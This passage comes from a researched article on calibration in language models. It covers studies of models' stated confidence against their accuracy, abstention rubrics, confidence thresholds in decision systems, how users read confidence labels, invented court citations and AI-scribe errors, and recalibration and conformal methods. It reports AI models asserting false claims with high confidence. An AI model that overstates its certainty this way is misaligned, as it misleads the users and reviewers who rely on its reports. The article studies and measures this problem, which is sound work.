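The experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Without a stated rule, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 to 14 percent, but its accuracy also fell, from 49 to 42 percent. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who compared only accuracy would reject the method. Under open rubrics, the method improved scores for every model at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the models did not abstain and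 instead used the comparison to choose the better of the two answers.

A smaller comparison suggests that abstentions can reflect real gaps in knowledge. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions when it was not told how answers would be scored. When Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty and that it should always guess, it declined only 1.5 percent. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9 percent of the additional answers were correct.

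Users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions, so a model that abstains well when an open rubric states the penalty may still guess in ordinary conversation, a weakness Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The scoring also has no category for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1874".

### Models that give their confidence as a number

Measuring the calibration gap requires a test that collects confidence scores. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, for a probability between 0 and 1 on six sets of questions. All except o3 ran without randomness, and on five of the six sets the models wrote brief reasoning before giving a number.

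Average confidence was 88 percent and accuracy 79 percent, a gap of 9 points. Weighting the six sets equally lowers both figures, to about 80 and 73 percent, but leaves a similar gap of 7 points. These averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Average confidence | Right | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR, logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
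| HaluEval, rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval, predicting age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ, science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN, reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |

The models were overconfident on the harder tasks and underconfident on the two easiest. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. It arises when confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, and rises more slowly as they get easier.

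Most models were very overconfident on the logic puzzles. Four of them solved at least 95 percent, and their average confidence ranged from 15 points below their accuracy to 4 points above it. The other seven solved 29 to 45 percent and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. GPT-4o, for example, reported an average confidence of 86 percent but got 36 percent right. These results cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers excluded any question for which a model didn't return a usable answer. Across all the tasks, they also discarded 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which may have removed some of the most candid answers.

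Models also differed on the same task. On the true-or-false trivia, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 99 percent confidence and was right 85 percent of the time, while o3 reported 83 percent and was right 86 percent of the time. On HaluEval, o3 averaged 54 percent confidence and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96 percent. A model that could not tell the true answers from the false ones should have reported about 52 percent. The HaluEval prompt presented each supplied answer as the model's own earlier answer, which may have enlarged the gap between confidence and accuracy, since models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own.

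### Difficulty and reasoning in LifeEval

Tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. They tell the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and ask it to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age. A wider range makes the question easier.

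No individual death has to confirm or refute the guess, because official US life tables give its probability of success. For a guess of k years and a range of r, that probability is

p = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the probability that the person survives from their current age to age i, and qᵢ is the probability of dying at that age. A tester can therefore compare the model's confidence with a known probability on every question, which is impossible in most tests.

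With a range of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent, but their guesses had a 9.6 percent chance of success. With a range of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5 percent and the chance of success was 92.0 percent. The same models were therefore overconfident by about 25 points or underconfident by about 12, depending only on how precise the guess had to be.

The researchers classified five models as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and six as chat models. Their guesses were about equally good, but their confidence scores were not:

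| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average chance of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and chance of success | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Increase in overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The last row measures the hard-easy effect. A model whose guesses are close to the best possible but whose confidence doesn't vary with difficulty would score 10 points. Claude Haiku 3 scored 9.96, so it reported about the same confidence on hard questions as on easy ones.

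Some of the reasoning models may have done better than the chat models because they had memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to look for specific table values in the written reasoning, and it found strong evidence of them in 71 percent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. Memorisation cannot explain all of the difference, because the two Claude Sonnet models showed almost no such evidence and still had lower calibration errors (0.04 and 0.06) than every chat model.

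The "reasoning" and "chat" labels are also an imperfect guide to what the models did. The two Sonnet models, labeled as reasoning models, solved fewer than half of the logic puzzles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled as a chat model, solved 97 percent. The groups differ in age, size and training, so a researcher would have to test the same model with reasoning on and off to isolate the effect of reasoning.

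### Open answers and multiple choice

The answer format can change the measured gap between confidence and accuracy as much as the choice of model. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models the same factual questions in two ways. The models either wrote their own answer and gave a confidence score, or chose between the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. When asked who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton with 93 percent confidence, but the winner was Michio Sugeno.

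| Model and questions | Right, open answer | ECE, open answer | Right, four options | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35% | 0.450 | 73% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8% | 0.750 | 47% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SimpleQA | 6% | 0.799 | 45% | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 90% | 0.071 | 96% | 0.083 |
| GPT-4-turbo, TriviaQA | 90% | 0.025 | 95% | 0.048 |

On the difficult SimpleQA questions, adding answer options reduced the calibration error of all nine models. For GPT-4o-mini, this seems to be mainly because accuracy rose by 39 points when the correct answer was among the options. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its expected calibration error, or about 83 percent with open answers and 79 percent with options. Chhikara took the idea of adding options from psychology, where people become less overconfident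 after considering alternatives, but GPT-4o-mini's confidence hardly changed.

Multiple-choice questions can hide the overconfidence that users would see when a model has to write its own answer. They also remove most abstentions. GPT-4o left 8 percent of the SimpleQA questions unanswered when it had to write an answer, but almost none when it had options. On the easier TriviaQA questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo were more accurate with options but slightly worse calibrated.

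### Humanity's Last Exam

Some of the largest published calibration errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of fields. Its creators wrote it because leading models had almost perfect scores on many older tests. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 no model exceeded 30 percent accuracy and most had calibration errors above 70 percent. If a model answered 10 percent of the questions correctly and reported an average confidence of 80 percent, its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 70 points.

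Those errors partly reflect the deliberate choice of difficult questions, so the same models could have a much smaller gap on everyday requests.

The figures are also out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives an accuracy of 74.2 percent with tools. At that accuracy, the model can be overconfident by at most 25.8 points on average, which would happen if it reported 100 percent confidence in every answer. The actual gap could be much smaller, but measuring it requires the model's reported confidence as well as its accuracy.

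### What developers publish

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* examined public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none includes calibration. The paper presents these releases as examples, so reports on others may include it. Like Hu and colleagues, the paper calls for a calibration score with every benchmark result, and it adds that reviewers should treat a missing score as a flaw in the method.

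Cost is unlikely to stop developers from measuring overconfidence. Most benchmarks already grade answers as right or wrong, so a developer only has to collect a confidence score with each answer. Michael and colleagues used about $1,500 worth of computing and model access to test all eleven models.

Developers publish some related measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 used plain accuracy on SimpleQA, although accuracy was not meant to be that test's main measure. Outside testers may influence this practice more than appeals for better reporting do. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's main index, which gives developers a reason to care about wrong answers as well as right ones.

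Published figures can also change after release. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI altered several results in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it on 3 September. Some changes improved Astra's numbers or worsened those of Anthropic's models. OpenAI also published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on 9 September to expand on the limits of its alignment tests. Citations of such figures should include the date of the version used.

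### Which results can be compared

The safest comparisons are between models that took the same version of a test under the same conditions. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon both took version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, so their error rates can be compared. Fable 5.2's net score of 67 and Fable 5.1's 43 come from different versions. Removing easy questions lowered most models' scores, so the rise probably reflects real improvement, but the 24-point difference does not measure the size of that improvement.

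Small differences in score may not be meaningful, even for a single version of a model. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 in June 2026, but its September figures for the same model imply 43. The tested system may also include more than one model. Anthropic routes some requests that its safety filters flag to Claude Opus 4.8. In June, this happened in about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, mostly on scientific questions.

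Error rates should also have the same denominator when they are compared. GPT-5.5's 86 percent hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience corresponds to errors in about 39 percent of the answers it gave, and the 39 percent figure is more comparable to the share of accepted claims that are wrong.

A net score cannot be converted into a calibration gap either. About 87 percent of Fable 5.2's full answers were right. The model would be overconfident if its average confidence in those answers were 95 percent and underconfident if it were 80 percent, but its net score would be 67 in both cases.

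Calibration gaps from different sets of questions are also hard to compare, because they depend on the mix of questions. In the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4o was underconfident by 5 points on science questions and overconfident by 50 points on logic puzzles. A test with nine science questions for every puzzle would therefore show an average gap of about half a point.

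## What goes wrong when a decision rests on a confidence threshold

A threshold turns a small difference in score into a different action. If the threshold is 0.9, a claim scored 0.91 goes straight into a contract or a medical record, while a claim scored 0.89 waits for a person to check it. Scores that are too high push false claims over the threshold. The damage depends on how much harm an error does compared with the benefit of a correct action.

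### When acting on a score pays

Suppose that acting on a correct claim gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses L points, and holding back gives 0. If the claim has a probability p of being correct, the expected gain from acting is

p − (1 − p)L = (1 + L)(p − t), where t = L/(1 + L)

The expected gain from acting is positive only when p, the probability that the action is correct, is above the threshold t, so the system should act only then. If an error loses nine times as much as a correct action gains, t is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues apply the same rule to test scores in their open rubrics.

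Holding back is often worth more than 0, because a person can then check the claim. Suppose the check subtracts k points, with k below 1, and always leads to the right action. Holding back then scores 1 − k, so acting without a check is better only if p exceeds 1 − k/(1 + L). With L = 9 and k = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.98. When a check subtracts few points, a system should therefore act on its own much less often than the basic rule suggests.

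The rule depends on the real probability p, but a system has only the score. Miscalibration changes the decision only when the two lie on different sides of t. With a threshold of 0.9, a score of 0.99 does no harm if the claim's real probability is 0.93. If a claim scores 0.92 but has a probability of 0.80, the system acts and loses 1 point on average. A score can also be too low. If a claim scores 0.88 but has a probability of 0.95, the system does not act and misses an expected gain of 0.5 points.

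### What a calibration gap of 0.10 costs

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the system accepts 600 with an average score of 0.95, but only 85 percent of them are correct. With L = 9, the expected gain based on the scores is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or +0.50 per claim. The actual result is 0.85 − 0.15 × 9, or −0.50 per claim. Over all 600 claims, the developer expects to gain 300 points but loses 300, which is worse than if the system had withheld every claim.

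The difference between the predicted and actual results is the calibration gap multiplied by 1 + L, so the same gap of 0.10 can be tolerable in one application and ruinous in another. The table shows the results of accepting the same 600 claims at different penalties.

| Penalty L | Threshold from the rule | Promised gain per claim | Actual gain per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.90 | +0.70 |
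| 3 | 0.75 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| 9 | 0.90 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0 | −2.00 |

For any penalty between about 5.7 and 19, the average score implies that accepting the 600 claims pays, although it loses points.

Raising the threshold helps only if the scores separate correct claims from incorrect ones among the highest-scoring claims. Suppose half of the 600 claims score 0.98 on average and are correct 93 percent of the time, while the other half score 0.92 on average and are correct 77 percent of the time. Accepting only the first half turns the loss of 300 points into a gain of 90. If both halves were correct 85 percent of the time, the stricter threshold would only halve the loss.

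The penalty is also hard to estimate, and the estimate matters most when errors are very serious. A threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a penalty of 99, and a threshold of 0.999 to a penalty of 999.

### Why losses can grow once a system is in use

A threshold also determines which claims people review. In the example, reviewers who receive the 400 withheld claims can catch at most 145 errors, and no one reviews the 90 errors above the threshold. The withheld claims have an average score of 0.69, and 64 percent of them are correct, a gap of 0.05. The gap among the accepted claims is twice as large, so a developer who relied on the reviewers' results would underestimate it.

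Checking a random sample of accepted claims would correct that estimate. In a sample of 30, a reviewer would find four or five errors on average, compared with one or two if the scores were calibrated. If the reviewer instead checked every accepted claim and caught two thirds of the 90 errors, the remaining 30 would subtract 270 points, and the system would gain 240 overall, before accounting for the review itself. But a developer who introduced a threshold to save on reviewing has little reason to review every accepted claim.

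The questions people ask may also change after the developer has set the threshold. Suppose, as before, that accepted claims are correct 90 percent of the time on well-known topics and 60 percent of the time on obscure ones. With L = 9, claims on well-known topics break even, and claims on obscure topics lose an average of 3 points each. If the share of accepted claims that concern obscure topics rises from one in six to half, the average loss per claim rises from 0.50 to 1.50 points. The average confidence score and the coverage may stay the same, so a developer who monitors only those two numbers would not notice the change. This could happen because people who find that a tool handles routine questions well may start asking it harder ones. Replacing the model can cause a similar problem, because a score of 0.9 from the new model may correspond to a different accuracy.

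Some systems generate several candidate answers and use the one with the highest score. This favours answers whose scores are too high. Suppose every candidate has a 70 percent chance of being correct, and its score is 0.70 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The scores are right on average, but the highest of ten averages about 0.85 and the highest of a hundred about 0.95, even though the chosen answer still has a 70 percent chance of being correct.

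| Candidates | Average of the highest score | Chance that it exceeds 0.9 | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 21% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 90% | 70% |

A threshold of 0.9 therefore rejects almost all answers generated as the only candidate, but accepts most answers picked from a hundred candidates. With L = 9, these accepted answers lose 2 points each on average.

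Choosing the highest-scoring candidate leads to overconfidence because these scores fail Dawid's stricter test of calibration, which requires 90 percent of the candidates that score 0.9 to be correct. If the scores passed that test and the candidates were independent, choosing the highest would introduce no bias. The bias is smaller when the candidates' errors are alike, as they may be when one model writes and scores them all. A threshold alone can have a similar effect, because claims with overestimated scores are more likely to pass it. A model whose average confidence matches its accuracy over all its claims can therefore still be overconfident in the ones a system accepts.

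### Tasks with several steps

Errors accumulate when a model works through a task in steps that each depend on the one before. If the chance of success at each step is independent of the others, the probability that all the steps succeed is the product of their separate probabilities, as with the claims in a long answer.

| Steps | Success if each step is 95% reliable | Success if each step is 85% reliable | Difference |
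|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

If a model assigns 0.95 confidence to each step of a ten-step task but gets each step right only 85 percent of the time, someone who multiplies the scores will expect the task to succeed about 60 percent of the time, when it will actually succeed about 20 percent of the time.

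Even perfectly calibrated scores can mislead if the system applies the threshold to each step separately. In a task with ten independent steps, each scored at 0.95, every step passes a threshold of 0.9, but the whole task succeeds only 60 percent of the time. If success gains one point and failure loses nine, the average loss is 3 points per task. If each step is only 85 percent reliable, the average loss is 7 points. For the whole task to succeed 90 percent of the time, each step has to be about 99 percent reliable.

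Real steps are rarely independent. If the same misunderstanding causes every failure, the steps tend to fail together, and ten steps that are each 85 percent reliable could all succeed as often as 85 percent of the time. Checks along the way also help, since a failed test can stop the task before a programming error does any harm. But an undetected false claim becomes part of the text the model works from in the next step. When Zhou and colleagues gave models misleading passages, the models' uncertainty generally fell, so later scores may not reveal the earlier error.

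### What readers infer from an answer

Many decisions involve no numerical threshold. A reader forms an impression of how likely an answer is to be right, then relies on it or looks further. The reader's confidence serves as the score.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. In the study, 301 people read questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They saw only the text, not the model's confidence score. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

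In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. The scores, which came from token probabilities or from asking the model whether its answer was true, separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the participants did:

| Model that answered | AUROC of the model's score | AUROC of participants' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
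| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models thus produced useful information about their reliability that the text did not convey. Participants were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers, which may partly reflect how the questions were selected. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from the whole range of model scores, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55 percent of them correctly and PaLM2 50 percent. People used to more accurate answers would have overestimated the accuracy of these.

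A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase saying how sure it was.

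The researchers then kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's score, for example "I am not sure" with a low score. People's confidence was then better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but their own choices on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time, and when they chose another one, they were right less often than the model. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the person can decline to act or find a better answer.

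A confidence label can mislead people if it is unrelated to correctness. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The researchers varied whether the answer was correct and what appeared with it: confidence shown as a label, speech bubble or percentage; source icons; sources with confident or doubtful wording; or nothing. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

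Participants rated the accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. Answers labelled high-confidence averaged 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those labelled low-confidence. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The label affected ratings about as much as correctness did, although the researchers had assigned it at random. They found no sign that its effect differed between correct and incorrect answers, so a high-confidence label made wrong answers look more accurate too.

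Both effects were small. The participants had no decision to make and saw only one answer each, so they had little reason to study the label. The experiment is therefore better evidence about first impressions than about how people would use scores from a system they knew well.

When the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Trust fell most after wrong answers given with high confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging to trust, though part of the larger fall may be the loss of trust that the label had added at the start.

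Another problem is that users may interpret the same score differently. In interviews with eight users aged 16 to 29, some took a confidence percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant took "very confident" to mean that the system had already verified the answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that." A user who understands scores this way won't check the high-confidence answers that the system has also left unchecked.

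A chatbot's style can also affect how much people trust it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 participants, who believed they were testing a new health assistant. The chatbot gave everyone false information, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

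Some participants also saw a warning icon, an optional button for checking the claim, or a button they had to click before continuing. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. They may have been more sceptical from the start, so the comparison probably overstates the optional button's effect.

Giving people more information does not always improve their decisions. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments, which found that explanations tend to make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources they can verify reduce reliance on incorrect ones. Marking uncertain words also reduces overreliance, but it often takes readers more time and doesn't reliably help them decide when to trust the model.

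### How wrong advice affects the willingness to say "I don't know"

People can decline to use a model's answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how often they do so when the answer is wrong. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always leave a question unanswered. Some could also consult a model, Step 3.5 Flash, which gave short answers without a confidence score and almost always got these questions wrong.

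In the first experiment, participants without the model declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who could consult it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. The difference was larger this time, with rates of 44 percent without the model and 3 percent with it.

Some participants in the second experiment earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and received nothing for declining to answer. This is the threshold rule with L = 1, so a participant should answer only when more than 50 percent confident. The table shows these participants' results. The shares of wrong answers and the earnings are calculated from the published figures, which are treated as shares of all six questions.

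| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 21% | 2% |
| Right | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong | 46% | 81% |
| Average confidence | 38% | 74% |
| Average result over six questions | −8 cents | −38 cents |

Participants without AI did not follow the rule well. Even if they had reported zero confidence whenever they declined, their average confidence in the questions they answered would have been only 48 percent, so they must have answered many questions they should have declined. Participants with AI mostly acted in line with their beliefs, since an average confidence of 74 percent justifies answering, but the advice had raised their confidence far above their accuracy. A larger penalty would not fix this by itself, because a person who applies the right threshold to an inflated probability still accepts too many answers.

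With payments at stake, people were more careful about the advice. They consulted the model on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their share of right answers rose from 10 to 17 percent. In the third experiment, which reminded participants of the payments before every question, those with AI available declined to answer 8 percent of the time, up from 2 percent without payments. Without AI, participants declined 41 percent of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the payments on how often people declined, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

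The fourth design displayed advice automatically, as search engines do with AI summaries, instead of letting participants choose whether to ask for it. With payments, participants declined 7 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent when they saw no advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions to make the model fail, so these figures do not estimate how often AI advice harms people in ordinary use. When advice is usually right, answering more questions is sensible. The penalty for an error here was 10 cents, and people might decline to answer more often if an error could lose them a job or harm a patient.

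### Documented errors in courts, medicine and business

The best-documented confident errors are invented court cases. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since built a database of similar cases, which contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves.

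The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth through late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, though some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools and does not consider hallucinated citations a major problem overall.

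The database cannot give an error rate. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The count therefore omits errors that nobody noticed, and there is no matching count of AI-assisted filings without errors.

These cases also show only that the model's tone was confident, not that its confidence scores were high. ChatGPT does not show its users a score, so the lawyers in *Mata* had only the wording to go by. An analysis on Social Science Space of incidents up to December 2025 found that most records do not identify the model, so researchers cannot easily reconstruct the scores. Some of the invented citations might have had low token probabilities or changed from one attempt to the next, and a threshold could have stopped those. But looking up a citation takes very little effort compared with the harm of a court sanction,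 so under the rule for easy checks, almost no score would be high enough to justify skipping it.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, can put false claims into medical records that other people trust. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test by Fox, Markham and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one simulated consultation, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace. The scribe recorded the splint as applied. The clinician had mentioned a splint, so a check that looked only for matching words could have missed the error.

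*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports a more serious invention, found by a real patient. She had agreed to AI transcription, and the resulting medical letter included a false statement that she had used psychedelic mushrooms. In England, the patient organisation Healthwatch found scribes that got drug names and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of scribes in use at 27 and notes that none comes under medical-device regulation. These accounts, too, concern errors stated as plain fact in a note or letter, and they give no confidence scores.

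Professional publishers have made similar mistakes. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, describes hallucinated material in a report by the accounting and consulting firm. The scale is much larger in science. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented citations. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them.

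## Methods that bring confidence closer to correctness

A developer can narrow the calibration gap by correcting the model's confidence scores after training or by training the model to report better ones. Withholding more low-confidence claims can also lower the error rate, but it removes correct answers too. Fewer correct answers are lost when the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones well, and simple corrections do not improve that separation.

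### Correcting scores after training

Recalibration converts each of a model's confidence scores into a new one without changing the model. The developer fits the conversion to graded answers that the model was not trained on.

Platt scaling turns a score s into log-odds, z = ln(s/(1 − s)), and then into a corrected score q:

q = σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The developer chooses the a and b that minimise the logarithmic score on the graded answers. Temperature scaling has only one number to choose, the temperature T:

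q = σ(z/T)

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 does the opposite. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, if all the claims in a bin have the same score, the best temperature is 1.66. It lowers 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.70 and leaves 0.50 unchanged, so ECE falls from 0.08 to about 0.01.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being correct. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines it as the non-decreasing step function f that minimises Σᵢ (f(sᵢ) − cᵢ)², where cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program can find f as follows:

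1. Sort the graded answers by score, and give each one its outcome, 0 or 1, as a provisional value.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two groups and give them their joint average.
3. Repeat until the values never fall.

Suppose five answers, ordered from lowest to highest score, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. Isotonic regression corrects their scores to 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Two correct answers are far too little evidence for a score of 1, which shows why *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018) warns that the method can overfit small samples.

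Guo and colleagues compared these methods on a 110-layer image classifier, using 5,000 labelled images to fit the corrections. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent, and isotonic regression to 5.0 percent. A more flexible version of Platt scaling, with about 10,000 parameters, overfitted the 5,000 images and raised ECE to 25.5 percent. A developer with few graded answers should therefore start with the simplest correction. The graded answers must also resemble those the system will give in use, since a temperature fitted to trivia may be wrong for legal questions.

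### Why recalibration cannot pick out the errors

A correction is strictly increasing if a higher original score always gives a higher corrected score. Temperature scaling of a single score and Platt scaling with a positive slope a both have this property. They preserve the ranking of claims, including ties, so AUROC stays the same. The error rate at every level of coverage also stays the same, because any threshold on the corrected scores selects the same claims as some threshold on the original ones.

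In the example, temperature scaling gives all 600 top-scoring claims a score of 0.85, including the 90 errors. Isotonic regression can't separate the errors from the correct claims either, because it always gives equal scores the same value.

Temperature scaling can change the ranking of answers by confidence only when it uses the logits of several answer options. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.60 and splits the rest equally among three other options. On another question, it gives its answer 0.58 and the only other option 0.42. A temperature of 2 lowers the scores to 0.41 and 0.54, which reverses their order. The order changes because temperature scaling uses the probabilities of the rejected options as well as the score.

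Other information, such as a claim's topic, can help in the same way. For the 600 claims split by topic earlier, separate corrections would give the 500 on well-known topics a score of 0.90 and the 100 on obscure topics a score of 0.60. The system could then withhold the claims on obscure topics, which would remove 40 of the 90 errors but also 60 correct claims. The developer would need graded answers on both kinds of topic to fit these corrections.

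A correction can prevent losses even if it does not change the ranking. With a corrected score of 0.85, the 600 claims fall below the threshold of 0.9, so the system avoids the 300-point loss calculated earlier for a penalty of nine.

### Withholding claims to meet a stated error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses graded examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to answers that contain several claims. The developer first chooses α, the share of answers that may still contain an error, and then follows these steps:

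1. Collect n answers, split them into claims, and score and grade every claim.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold r at which all the remaining claims are correct.
3. Sort the n values of r from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In new answers, withhold every claim with a score below this value.

With 99 graded answers and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th lowest value. If a new question comes from the same source as the others, its r is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the threshold. When it is no higher, every claim that remains in the answer is correct.

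The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores make the system withhold more claims. In the five-claim paragraph about the Lindmoor lighthouse, the false opening date had a score of 0.95, so r is just above 0.95, and only one of the three correct claims remains at that threshold. If more than a tenth of the graded answers contained errors with scores this high, the system would have to use a similarly high threshold for every answer. It could also meet the guarantee by withholding every claim, since an empty answer contains no errors.

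The guarantee depends on new questions being like the graded ones. Mohri and Hashimoto note that a drastic change in the questions can invalidate it, and that it applies on average and not to each question. For example, if five in six questions concern well-known topics, where 5 percent of answers contain an error, and the rest concern obscure topics, where 35 percent do, the overall error rate is 10 percent. If users then ask about both kinds of topic equally often, the overall rate rises to 20 percent.

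The true share of error-free answers also depends on which graded answers the developer happened to collect. With 99 of them, it varies around 90 percent with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

Filtering claims one by one can also remove a claim but keep another that depends on it. A system might withhold the claim that Edith Marr designed the lighthouse but keep the claim that it was her first. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this with a graph of the logical links between claims, so that the filtered answer still makes sense. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method requires the true links, which may be unavailable in practice.

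### A reward for honest confidence

Training can change how a model ranks claims by confidence, as well as the size of its confidence scores. This training requires a proper scoring rule as the reward, and one can be derived from the open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues.

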